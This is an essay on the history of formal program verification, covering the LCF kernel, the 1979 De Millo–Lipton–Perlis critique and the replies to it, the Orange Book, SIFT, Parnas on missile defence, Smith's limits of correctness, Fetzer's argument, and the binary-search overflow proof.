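In the 1970s, Robin Milner found a good answer to the question of who checks the verifier. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes how his system, Edinburgh LCF, relied on a small proof kernel, as Isabelle still does. In such a system, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel can create a theorem. The kernel has one function for each rule of the logic. For instance, one function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B".

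Users can write search programs of any complexity, but these can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. A bug in a search program may stop it from finding a proof, but it cannot make a false statement into a theorem, so users' code does not compromise correctness, as Paulson (2017) writes in *Computational Logic*. The kernel checks each step as it happens, so the system does not have to store the proof, and there need not be a 20,000-line document that nobody reads.

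People still have to trust the kernel, the logic, and the compiler and hardware used to run the kernel. But a kernel can be small enough for experts to read closely, and they have good reason to, because every proof in the system depends on it. They can also criticize it, use it for years on unrelated problems, and compare it with a second checker. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought activities like these made theorems believable. Here people apply them to the kernel instead of to each verification. Trusting the kernel after this scrutiny is not blind faith, though the scrutiny doesn't give certainty any more than the social process in mathematics does.

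A small proof checker can therefore replace the readers who look for invalid steps in a proof, and it does this much better than they do when the proof is long. The 1979 argument relies on the false claim that nothing can replace these readers, so its conclusion that verifications cannot affect anyone's confidence does not follow.

Readers may also notice that a theorem does not express what its author meant, which a checker cannot do. Computational Complexity reports that, in the 2021 discussion, Lipton described proving that a program met its specification and then realizing that every possible program met it.

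Readers also learn from proofs. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, contrasts two results about packing spheres as tightly as possible. Thomas Hales proved the three-dimensional case with extensive computer calculations, and he set out to produce a formal proof because the referees could not fully check the original. Maryna Viazovska proved the eight-dimensional case without such help. Several mathematicians understood her proof within days, and within a week it had led to a proof for 24 dimensions. Lipton thinks a great proof should make new work possible in this way. But Hales's case also shows why a proof checker is useful when readers cannot be sure a proof is correct.

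Asperti and colleagues suggest having computers certify that a statement is true and people explain why. This division of work may have smaller drawbacks for software than for mathematics, because someone who relies on a payroll program needs it to pay the right amounts and can do without a beautiful explanation of why it does. But a programmer who later has to change the program does need an explanation, and knowing that the old version passed the checker does not provide one.

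## The 1979 argument that proofs will not scale to real software

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought verification would fail even if people came to trust machine-checked proofs, because ordinary commercial software is large, irregular and always changing. Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving—Again*, still called this the key to the debate. He wrote that statements about the correctness of real systems are terribly complex and full of special cases, and that mathematical proof does not suit them.

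### The step nobody can formalize

People start with an informal idea of what they want from a program, but the program itself is a formal text. De Millo and colleagues concluded that some step between the two must be informal. They thought this was self-evident and were dismayed that anyone disputed it.

Part of the dispute was about where the informal step occurs. The 1977 version put it between the specification and the program. Dijkstra objected in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* that people had already derived programs formally from their specifications. The 1979 version put it between the requirement and the program. That version of the claim is right, because a proof cannot start from a requirement that nobody has written down precisely.

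Maurer accepted this in his letter to *Communications of the ACM*. He admitted that most people in the field, himself included, had long held the view under attack, but said it had been obsolete for at least two years. He now distinguished program correctness (the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (the specification is what the users wanted). He wrote that people can prove program correctness, but "we have no way of proving what users want". He added that specification errors are usually more common.

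How much is a proof worth if it covers the rarer kind of error? Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical and econometric software for ten years, wrote that he could not recall one case in which a proof would have been useful. In his experience, adequate testing always finds the serious programming errors, which are usually easy to fix. Errors in the specification are worse. Neither tests nor proofs reveal them, because the program does what the specification requires. Users notice them quickly, and fixing them often means rewriting much of the system.

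Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing existing software. Enhancements for users took 40% of those hours (about 19% of all staff hours), while emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% (about 8%). The survey supports Hill's view of where the money went, although an enhancement may reflect a new wish rather than a mistake in the old specification, and the figures leave out debugging before release. Hours are also a poor measure of harm, because an error that destroys a spacecraft may take ten minutes to correct.

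Joshua Turner of the insurer Penn Mutual Life went further, arguing that the machine-readable specification a verifier needs is just another program, about as long as the one being verified and as likely to contain mistakes. If so, a verifier could show only that two encodings of the same requirement agree. In their reply, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis asked why anyone should write the program at all if writing the specification was any less error-prone.

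But a specification can describe the result without describing how to produce it. A specification of sorting requires that the output be in order and contain the same elements as the input. That takes a line or two, however long and ingenious the sorting program is. Haigh, in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, recalls learning as a computer science student that a specification describes what a program should change, and that any number of programs can satisfy it. Turner's objection is much stronger for software whose rules are arbitrary, because the specification has to list every rule.

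### Changing the specification to fit the program

De Millo and colleagues also argued that checking a program against its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, which they rarely do in real projects. When a program fails during development, programmers change it using what they know about the specification, or they change the specification using what they learned from the failure about the program. The two then no longer provide separate evidence of what the software should do.

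Maurer replied that someone still has to do the mathematical part, however hard it is to find out what users want. This is true, but it does not address the worry about independence.

A better reply is that deriving a program from its specification, as Dijkstra recommended, does no harm. If the specification requires the same elements in order, any program that meets it sorts, no matter who wrote it or what they had read first. The danger comes from changing the specification to fit the program. Suppose users want the first of several equal entries, but a search program may return any of them. A programmer who cannot complete the proof may weaken the postcondition until the program satisfies it. The proof then succeeds, but users can still get the wrong entry.

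Tests have the same weakness when a programmer runs the program and copies its output into the list of expected results. In both cases, someone who knows what the users want should review the change. The objection justifies such reviews but not omitting the proof.

### Three thousand pay rates

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave the payroll of the French National Railroad as their extreme example of a messy specification. It needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. They wrote that the specification of a serious compiler or operating system fills volumes and that nobody believes it is complete. Specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves and change daily or even hourly. They also cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered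 unverifiable by definition.

Maurer had no direct answer to the pay rates, but one can separate the rates from the calculation. Let R be a table that gives the rate R(c) for each category of work c, and let h(c) be the hours an employee worked in that category. The specification can then require that, for every table R,

pay = the sum of h(c) × R(c) over all categories c.

A proof of this covers 3,000 rates as easily as three, and it still holds when the railway raises its wages. Somebody has to check the table against the wage agreement, as they would without a proof. The approach works less well for the rules that decide which category an hour belongs to. If those rules have hundreds of exceptions, so does the specification, and a person has to get each one right.

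Dijkstra was less patient with such examples. The 1977 version had said that real programs deal with human activity and are "thus detailed and messy", and he denied that one followed from the other. He thought the "problems of the real world" are what remains when people refuse to apply the solutions. H. Lienhard, who worked on real-time control software in Switzerland, agreed with the paper that formal verification did not work. But he thought programming with hourly changes and "glue" was as remote from reality as anything the verifiers did.

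De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out that nobody had ever verified a Cobol system that prints real checks (Cobol was the main language of business software). Maurer agreed, but attributed this to Cobol's many features, which researchers had taken a long time to learn to handle. He said proving programs correct had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive", and offered to prove a two-page check-writing program correct for about $10,000. His conditions were that somebody explain to him how the program worked and that he not be responsible for errors in the Cobol manuals.

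Maurer conceded that the proof was not worth buying at that price. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had denied that high stakes could justify verifying air-traffic control or missile systems, because they thought it was impossible to verify any system large enough for real work. But if the obstacle is cost, as the offer suggests, then the stakes do matter, and a proof too expensive to justify for payroll software may be worth buying for an aircraft.

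Their claim about algorithms that work "for no reason that anyone knows" was weaker. Their example was Reverse Cuthill–McKee, a method of reordering a large system of equations so that a computer can solve it more efficiently. For years programmers knew from experience that it was better than the plain Cuthill–McKee method, but nobody had proved it. According to the paper, this made every program that used it unverifiable. Maurer replied that one could prove such a program correct up to a conjecture, much as mathematicians prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. He conceded too much, because a program can be proved to give the right answer without a proof that its method is the fastest.

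### Building large proofs from small ones

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought verification had only one attractive defence, which they called the scaling-up argument. The argument was that researchers could already verify small programs, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and would gradually manage harder ones. Since large systems consist of small programs, the proof of a large system would be the sum of many small proofs.

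De Millo, Lipton and Perlis accepted the forecast about small programs but denied that large systems consist of them. They took programmers' talk of patches and "glue, spit and polish" seriously as a description of what production software contains. They wrote that looking after a sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten, and they saw no reason to believe that a big verification could be the sum of many small ones.

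Maurer thought this last claim showed simple ignorance of how proofs handle procedures, or subroutines, which other parts of a program can call. Once somebody has proved that a procedure meets its contract, {P} procedure {Q}, anyone who calls it must prove only that P holds for the values passed to it. They may then assume that Q holds for the result, without examining the procedure's code.

For example, let find(a, n, x) be the binary search proved correct earlier, and let the array a contain integers. This program uses it to count how often x occurs:

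```
first := find(a, n, x)
next  := find(a, n, x + 1)
count := next - first
```

The proof needs only the contract of find:

- Its precondition is that the array is sorted, so the counting program must require this too.
- After the first call, every element before position first is smaller than x, and every element from there onward is at least x.
- After the second call, every element before position next is smaller than x + 1. For integers, this means at most x. Every element from next onward is at least x + 1.

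So every element from position first up to, but not including, position next equals x, and no other element does. Position next cannot come before first, because the element at next would then have to be both smaller than x and at least x + 1. The count is therefore correct. In the array 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the program finds first = 1 and next = 3 for x = 1, and correctly reports two occurrences.

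This proof does not refer to low, high or mid. A system with a main program and n procedures therefore needs n + 1 proofs, as Maurer wrote, and each can be about as small as the piece of program it covers.

The second call requires the array to still be sorted, so the contract of find must also state that find does not change it. In a large system with a lot of shared data, a contract may have to list many things that a procedure does not change. Maurer himself mentioned another complication, call by reference, in which a procedure works directly on the caller's variables. For example, a procedure might set its first argument to 1 and its second to 2, with the postcondition that they end up as 1 and 2. If the caller passes the same variable twice, the postcondition requires that variable to equal both 1 and 2. The rule for calls has to exclude such cases or treat them separately.

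Composition also saves little work if the contracts are as complicated as the code. Maurer did not refute this part of the objection. He showed that proofs add up when a program consists of pieces with manageable contracts, but not that commercial programs consist of such pieces. In their reply, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis repeated that there was no continuity between small and large programs, and did not discuss his point about subroutines. Yet their own advice to build general, reusable structures that become more reliable with use also depends on being able to use a component without examining its insides each time.

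### One changed line

Real programs need constant maintenance, and De Millo and colleagues thought this "sounds the death knell for verification". A fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program, but only if the program stayed the same. Changing one line, or even one bit, can wreck a program in ways nobody can predict. They saw no reason why a verification should still hold after a one-line change, or why the changed program should be any easier to verify than the original.

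Maurer called this one of the most important fallacies in the paper. A small change can wreck a program, but a proof should stop applying when a correct program becomes incorrect. When a programmer carefully works out a correct change, most of the old proof still applies. Unchanged procedures still meet their contracts. He expected the change in the proof to be bigger than the change in the program, "but not that much bigger".

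If someone replaces the binary search inside find with a scan from left to right, they have to prove the new find correct, but the proof of the counting program still holds. If they change the contract so that find reports, say, the last occurrence of x, they have to recheck the proof of every program that calls it. The work a change requires therefore depends less on the number of lines changed than on whether it alters what other parts of the system rely on.

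Maurer gave no measurements, and neither did his opponents. Hill's survey suggests that many changes come from users who want something new, and these changes are the most likely to alter contracts. But one wrong line can wreck a program, which is a reason to check the program again after every change. Tests have to be repeated too, and a tester may not know which of a thousand tests a changed line affects, whereas a failed proof at least shows where the reasoning broke down.

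### The Titanic effect

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that designers build in redundancy because they do not fully understand their systems, and tend to remove it as they come to feel that a structure is provably right. When the system does fail, the failure is massive and uncontrolled. They called this the Titanic effect and claimed that the more strongly a designer believes a failure cannot happen, the more severe it is.

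Their evidence was that Euclid had no special error handling, which its designers justified by writing that "runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs". This does show that prominent advocates had drawn the dangerous conclusion, which was bad even on their own terms, since a compiler or processor fault can cause an error in a program whose proof is perfect. But the paper named no verified program that had failed in this way, and simply keeping the error handling would fix the problem.

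The paper added that a programmer whose program has passed the verifier still does not know the limits within which the program works. Maurer replied that the precondition states those limits, and that a program can check whether its input is within them before continuing. For machine limits, such as integer size, he wanted a further proof about the compiled program, and cited one he had published in 1976 for a flight-director program on an airborne minicomputer.

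Testing the precondition can take far more work than the search itself, though. Binary search needs at most 20 passes for a million elements, while checking that they are in order takes 999,999 comparisons. In practice the programmer has to trust whoever supplies the array to supply it in order.

Maurer expected the remaining bugs in verified programs to resemble a work-to-rule, in which employees slow everything down by obeying every regulation. In his example, a verified program might send out a check for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. That error is harmless, but an error caused by a gap in a missile system's specification might not be.

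Dijkstra accused the paper of confusing a love of perfection with a claim to have achieved it. Maurer compared verification to bridge engineers' calculations, which are approximate but still increase confidence. He also blamed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on designers who had not thought of proving that it would stand. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis called this explanation "a complete distortion of fact".

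They also wrote that if verification does not offer perfection, its supporters have to show that an imperfect proof is worth having. They said there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as ad hoc testing, and that they had seen only testimonials from verifiers. Their request for evidence was reasonable, and Maurer's letter contained none.

### What the paper did to the field

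William Gasarch, who attended the 2021 discussion with De Millo and Lipton, wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that the paper had a large effect: funding for program verification fell, and people discouraged students from entering the field. Talia Ringer, who works on formal proof at the University of Illinois, commented that the paper had caused many people to lose their jobs. Gasarch replied that the paper may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people stop working on a problem they believe is hopeless.

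None of this came with figures, names or dates, and Gasarch was summarizing a discussion in which the two speakers and the moderator all agreed. De Millo said in that discussion that he had looked through many papers in the field and that very few mentioned his. But this is weak evidence about the effect on careers, because people who leave a field do not write papers in it.

Some signs suggest that the attack worried researchers. McCarthy noted in 1985 that the idea of proving programs correct needed to be "refined a bit and defended against that attack". Haigh reports that the publisher of Cliff Jones's 1980 book on software development warned that "formal" in the title would halve its sales, though the publisher could have thought so without having heard of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis.

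*The Proof of Correctness Wars*, a later column in *Communications of the ACM*, reports instead that hardly any working programmers paid attention to verification before the paper, and that they kept ignoring it afterwards unless required to use it. Academics kept publishing on formal methods and advocating them, and the British government made them compulsory for some defence software. The column mentions no cut in funding.

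The teaching of formal methods also continued, at least in Britain. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had compared teaching verification to beginners with teaching open-heart surgery in an introductory biology course, and Maurer agreed with them on this point. Yet from 1986 the introductory programming course at the University of Manchester taught students to write formal specifications in VDM, a notation that Jones had helped to create. Haigh, who began studying there in 1991, remembers the course as training in describing what a program should do rather than in proving that the program did it.

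## Military money and the problem of wrong models, 1978 to 1986

After 1979, program verification still had customers who could pay for it. The US Defense Department wanted computers it could trust with secrets, and NASA wanted flight computers that almost never failed. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) wrote that the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on verification over the previous ten years, which helps explain why the field survived. Gasarch reported that funding fell, but he and Smith could both be right, since neither gave yearly figures.

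### The Orange Book

The Defense Department wrote its demand into a standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It first appeared in August 1983 and became a department-wide standard in December 1985, according to the *Trusted Product Evaluation Questionnaire*. The Orange Book sorted systems into four divisions, from D, the lowest, to A, the highest.

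The central rules for classified information gave every user and every file a level, such as Confidential or Secret, and a set of categories. A program working for a user could read a file only if the user's level was at least as high as the file's and the user's categories included all of the file's. It could write to a file only if the file's level was at least as high as the user's and the file's categories included all of the user's. The second rule prevented a program from copying the contents of a Secret file into an unclassified one.

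Rules like these are much better suited to proof than those of a railway payroll with 3,000 pay rates, because they fit in a paragraph and stay the same whatever users do with the computer.

The top class, A1, had the same security features as the class below it. The difference was in the evidence that developers had to supply:

- a formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the model was consistent with its axioms
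- a formal specification of the top level of the design, covering the part of the system that enforced the policy
- a demonstration that this specification agreed with the model, by formal proof where tools existed and by informal argument elsewhere
- a formal analysis of covert channels, which are ways of leaking information through something not meant for communication, such as how full a disk is.

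The required proofs did not cover the code. Developers had to show only informally that the program matched the specification, and could do so by hand. Testing had to find no design flaws, but a few correctable implementation flaws were acceptable. If a programmer reversed the comparison of two security levels, every required proof would still be valid, and only the informal check or a test could reveal the mistake.

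The class's official name, "verified design", was therefore accurate. The Orange Book left proofs about source code to a future class beyond A1 because they had turned out difficult. Even so, A1 created enough demand for proof tools that the National Computer Security Center published *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989) for the vendors who built them.

### SIFT, the flight computer

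NASA expected future aircraft to be so unstable that a crew could not take over if the computer failed. It therefore wanted the flight-control system to have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is an average of one failure in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even a thousand computers running side by side would take over a thousand years, on average, to produce one failure. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) explains that testing alone could not establish such a figure.

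SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) was an experimental computer with five to eight identical processors, designed to meet this target. At least three processors ran each task and the system used the majority answer, so two correct processors would outvote a faulty one. The software also had to keep the processors' clocks roughly synchronized and exclude any processor that had permanently failed.

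SRI International, a research institute in California, had the contract to prove the design correct. Its researchers described SIFT at four levels, from a list of axioms about what the whole system should do down to preconditions and postconditions for its Pascal procedures. They then set out to prove that each level implied the one above it. If they succeeded, any code that met the conditions at the bottom would also meet the axioms at the top, as long as enough processors were working.

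In July 1983, NASA brought about 20 researchers to Atlanta to examine this work. De Millo hosted the meeting, and Lipton and Gerhart took part alongside several leading verifiers. They learned that SRI had a machine-checked proof of one important property. If the system was in a "safe" state, it would run its scheduled tasks, give them correct inputs, and mask processor faults in the results. But the machine-checked proofs did not cover:

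- whether SIFT excluded failed processors correctly and in time
- clock synchronization
- the program running on the delivered machine (SRI had verified parts of a cleaned-up version)
- the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware
- the probability of failure, which was the reason for the whole project.

Many on the panel had expected much more. One publication had described the proof as complete "all the way from the most abstract specification" to the Pascal program, although it also stated that the part about excluding failed processors was missing. The panel agreed that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading".

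The specification also had problems. According to one comment, the experts needed a day and a half to understand the top level, which was supposed to be the easy part. The panel found that three axioms about ordinary mathematical concepts were inconsistent or did not mean what SRI had intended. Inconsistent axioms are especially dangerous because anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker could approve a false theorem without making a mistake. One participant remarked, in the language of the 1979 paper, that the method relied on a "social process" to find such errors, which seemed to have worked badly.

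Still, SRI reported that the verification effort had found four faults in the design, all of which required changes to the implementation. Even knowing what the faults were, its researchers could not think of a sequence of tests that would have exposed them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had asked for evidence that verification worked as well as testing, and this result was some evidence, although it came from the verifiers. SRI also found so many small errors in its specifications that it would now have little confidence in a proof not checked by machine.

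The proof may also have made work harder for application programmers. SIFT originally assigned tasks to processors as it ran, but the later design used fixed schedules, which the programmers had to prepare for every possible combination of working and faulty processors. The panel suspected that at least some of the changes were made to keep the proof manageable. If so, part of the difficulty had moved from the verified software into schedules that nobody had verified.

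SRI continued the work after the review. Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1987) reported further proofs that some assumptions of SIFT's reliability model followed from the detailed design.

### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars, needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, and direct weapons at the warheads within minutes. Smith cited an official estimate that the software would take at least ten million lines of code.

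David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft for years, joined a panel that advised the programme on computing. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the panel had nine members and paid them $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985, and the eight essays he sent with his resignation letter appeared as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

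Parnas began with a difference between software and other engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the input usually causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test some cases and trust the ones in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can produce completely different behaviour. Programs become reliable mainly because people use and repair them. As an example, Parnas mentioned computers that the military had used in Vietnam, carried in trucks with debugging notes on their walls.

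This would not be possible with missile defence. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and that war would be too short for repairs. The programmers would also have to guess what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack.

Parnas did not think proofs could take the place of experience. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines with neat mathematical specifications. He considered long proofs unreliable when only their authors had read them, and the one attempt he knew of to prove that a program would survive hardware failures had made "extremely unrealistic assumptions". (SIFT was such an attempt, though he did not name it.) Above all, he argued, nobody had a specification they could trust, and he wrote that even if someone gave him a proof about the missile-defence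 software, he would not know what it meant.

The first two objections concern the tools of 1985, and better tools could resolve them, but the objection about the specification applies whatever tools are used.

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, included Lipton and answered in December with *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The group concluded that the software was feasible if the designers kept the system simple and let its parts act with little coordination. It said tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases and would make the system much harder to test. If the parts were loosely connected, testers could test a few and infer how the whole system would perform.

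The group pointed out that nobody had tested America's nuclear missiles in a full-scale war either. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners assume that about 80% of such missiles would work.

That inference depends on the failures being independent. If each of 100 missiles has its own 20% chance of failing, about 80 will work. But if all 100 share a software error that appears only under attack, perhaps none will work, and 20 peacetime tests may not reveal the error. The group saw this danger and recommended using several different designs and having "red teams" invent attacks for simulations. Neither measure fully answers Parnas, because an enemy may do something that no designer or red team has thought of.

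The two sides also had different standards for success. Parnas judged the system by Reagan's promise, which required extremely high confidence that the defence would work the first time. The Eastport Study Group wanted mainly to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, and did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. A defence that stopped half the warheads might create that doubt and still leave many cities destroyed.

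Neither side relied on proof. The Eastport Study Group thought researchers had perhaps worried too much about mathematical ways to make software flawless, and wanted more work on software that stays useful despite errors. Bowyer (2002) describes a public debate in which Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum faced group members Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz.

### Smith and the rising moon

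On the day Parnas resigned, a congress of physicians against nuclear war opened in Budapest. Smith had written *The Limits of Correctness* for it. The paper opens with a false alarm, which Smith took from a 1972 book by Edmund Berkeley that cited newspaper reports. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

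Smith asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm. His argument that it would not goes like this:

1. People who design a computer system first form a model of the part of the world it deals with.
2. Every model leaves things out, and has to, because the world is too rich to describe completely.
3. The designers write both the specification and the program in terms of the model.
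4. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification.
5. The proof therefore compares two descriptions based on the same model, and leaves open whether the model fits the world.
6. But the computer acts in the world, so a proved program can still do the wrong thing.

Model theory, the branch of logic that relates formal sentences to mathematical structures, does not help with step 5 because it does not cover how those structures relate to radar stations and moons. Smith concluded that nobody had a theory of that second relation. He thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to describe such proofs as proofs of correctness, and suggested the term "relative consistency" instead.

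A simplified version of the moon case shows where the error is. Let A mean that the computer raises the alarm, E that the radar receives a certain kind of echo, and M that missiles are coming.

- A implies E. One could prove this about the program.
- E implies M. This is an assumption about the world.
- Therefore A implies M.

On the night of the false alarm, A and E were true and M was false. Even with a perfect proof of the first line, the conclusion would still have been wrong because the second line was wrong.

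Smith treated this as a separate problem from specifications that fail to express what people want. He illustrated such specifications with a program that must find numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer then forbids the number 1, it can return −1 and −14. In this example people know what they want but fail to write it down, whereas in the moon case they had a false belief about what causes echoes.

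Smith's example of a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees illustrates both problems. An owner who unplugs it, or puts a running toaster inside, has no grounds for complaint. But to cover such cases, a specification would have to describe how people use refrigerators, and nobody could list every possibility.

### Proof, or any engineering that uses models?

The argument applies to much more than proof. A simulator tests a warning system with the echoes its designers thought of, so if they forgot the moon, the simulator will omit it too. Smith accepted this and added that human reasoning also depends on partial models. The officers in 1960 had a model that included Khrushchev's travel plans, and it was useful because it differed from the computer's.

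Verifiers had already accepted Smith's main point. SRI told NASA in 1983 that it had verified only the properties of a mathematical model, and that testing remained essential because it depended on different assumptions. Smith's argument refutes the idea that a proof guarantees good behaviour in the world, including Hoare's claim that a program's text reveals what it will do "in any given environment". It does not show that proofs are useless, and Smith did not think they were.

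One advantage of proof here is that anyone who wants to prove that the alarm sounds only when missiles are coming has to write down the assumption that E implies M, and a radar engineer can then object to it. But this advantage disappears if the specification covers only signals. A program can be proved to meet the specification "Raise the alarm when echo E arrives" without any mention of missiles, so nobody has to write down the false assumption. Smith noticed that designers are under pressure to write specifications that cover only signals, because what happens outside the computer is so hard to formalize.

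The most detailed reply was *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin. He denied that every system depends on a model in Smith's sense. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is about the numbers themselves, so there is nothing else for a model to misrepresent. He also argued that a description can leave something out without being wrong, as "My jacket is red" is true even though it omits the size.

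Ladkin also argued that if people could know the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. Since they sometimes can tell, they must have some access to the world apart from the model, and could sometimes describe the world directly in the specification.

This refutes the claim that no system can be proved to do what people want, but it helps less with the systems that worried Smith. Ladkin agreed that for missile warning nobody may be able to establish precisely that the requirements match what people intend, and replied that this difficulty is not unique to computers. That is true, but it does not reduce the risk to anyone relying on the warning system.

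How much the argument matters depends on how well people can check the model. Smith thought models worked better for warehouse stocks or the flight paths of landing aircraft than for conflicts between people. Engineers could at least measure how often a SIFT processor broke down, whereas the builders of a missile defence would have had to predict what an enemy would do to defeat it. The question of how well a model can be checked also arises for the world models in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, and Fetzer raised a related question about the computer itself in 1988.

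## Fetzer's 1988 argument that programs on physical machines cannot be proved correct

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do when it runs a program. His objection concerned the machine itself, whereas the false alarm at Thule happened because the warning system's designers had misjudged the world outside the computer. *Communications of the ACM* published the paper that September, and ten researchers sent the journal a letter of protest. Other readers wrote more considered replies.

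### Logical structures and causal models

Fetzer separated algorithms from programs. An algorithm, such as the method of halving a sorted list until one position is left, is a logical structure. A program, as he used the word, is something a machine can run. He called it a causal model of the algorithm, since running it makes physical things happen. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee how a program will perform.
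2. Deduction gives certainty only about abstract objects.
3. An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove conclusively that it has some property.
4. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and people can find out how a physical system behaves only from experience.
5. Experience never gives certainty. A circuit that has added correctly a billion times may fail the next time.
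6. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

Fetzer concluded that a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" that works for programs in general is "not even a theoretical possibility".

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reported a shorter summary of Fetzer's argument from a letter by William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young. Its practical conclusion was that people have little to gain and much to lose from fruitless efforts to guarantee reliability when no guarantees are available. Fetzer called the summary perfectly reasonable, provided that the first premise described the beliefs of verification's advocates, not his own.

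Fetzer used two terms for the contrast in steps 3 and 4. **Absolute verification** is conclusive but concerns only abstract objects. The proof of binary search in the first section is an example, because no event in any computer could make it invalid. **Relative verification** concerns physical machines, but it is only as good as the evidence for its premises about them. An example is adding the premise that a certain computer carries out every instruction as its manual describes, and inferring that the search will work on that computer. We can show by logic alone that this inference is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. It is sound only if the premises are also true, and someone has to examine the machine to find that out.

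In a reply printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Fetzer attributed the view in step 1 to Hoare and Dijkstra, and said his target was a straw man only if Hoare's own position was a straw man. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" follow from its text. Barwise thought "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical object that represents them. Fetzer's argument defeats Hoare's claim if it is about the physical surroundings. The claim may still be true of the mathematical object, but then it is only as useful as the object is accurate.

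Fetzer also relied on a 1986 article in which Hoare called computers "mathematical machines" and programs "mathematical expressions". Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out in a letter to Barwise that Hoare immediately qualified these claims. Hoare described them as philosophical and moral principles, and conceded that "all the actual evidence is against them". Hoare's 1969 paper is therefore better evidence for Fetzer's reading than the 1986 article.

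### Proofs and proof sketches

Fetzer agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that verification could not do what its advocates wanted, but he thought their reason was wrong. He held that only a fully formal proof is genuine, so most published proofs in mathematics are sketches. The social process of reading and discussing a sketch tests whether it can be expanded into a genuine proof. A genuine proof, in his view, is conclusive even if nobody reads it.

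This is right about what makes a proof valid but, like Lamport's 1979 letter, does not explain what gives people good reason to believe a proof they have not read. A small proof checker can provide that reason, so the distinction helps the verifiers more than it helps Fetzer. His own objection would remain even if every proof were perfect.

### The overflow in binary search

The binary search from the first section seems to illustrate Fetzer's argument well. Its proof is valid, but the program can fail on a real computer, as Bloch reported in 2006.

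Suppose the computer uses 32-bit integers, which run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In most programming languages, a sum that is too large wraps around, so the result is the true sum minus 2³². Suppose also that the array has 1.5 billion elements, all smaller than x.

- In the first pass, low is 0 and high is 1,500,000,000, so mid is 750,000,000. The element there is smaller than x, and low becomes 750,000,001.
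- In the second pass, low + high should be 2,250,000,001, which is too large. The computer gets −2,044,967,295 instead, so mid is −1,022,483,648, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position.

The proof had established that low ≤ mid < high, which is now false. But the chip is working as its designers intended and follows a documented rule. Hoare had warned in 1969 that computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic, and that people need to choose their axioms carefully.

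With axioms for 32-bit integers, we must also prove that the result of each addition fits. For low + high, the invariant and the loop condition give low < high ≤ n, so low + high ≤ 2n − 1. This fits as long as n is at most 2³⁰, a little over a billion. For longer arrays, the proof fails at this step, which identifies the faulty line.

The programmer can then add n ≤ 2³⁰ to the precondition, or change the line to

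```
mid := low + (high - low) / 2, rounded down
```

Since 0 ≤ low < high ≤ n, the difference high − low is between 1 and n, so it fits in a 32-bit integer whenever n does. Half of that difference, rounded down, is smaller than the difference itself, so adding it to low gives a mid below high. Then mid + 1 is at most high, so both mid and mid + 1 fit too. The rest of the old proof still applies, and the program is now correct for every array whose length fits in a 32-bit integer.

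The overflow came from a poor description of the machine, and a proof based on a better description fixes the problem, so it is not an example of Fetzer's gap. As Martyn Thomas (2019) wrote in a mailing-list discussion of Fetzer, one can prove that a program will not overflow for any combination of inputs, and no feasible amount of testing can give that assurance.

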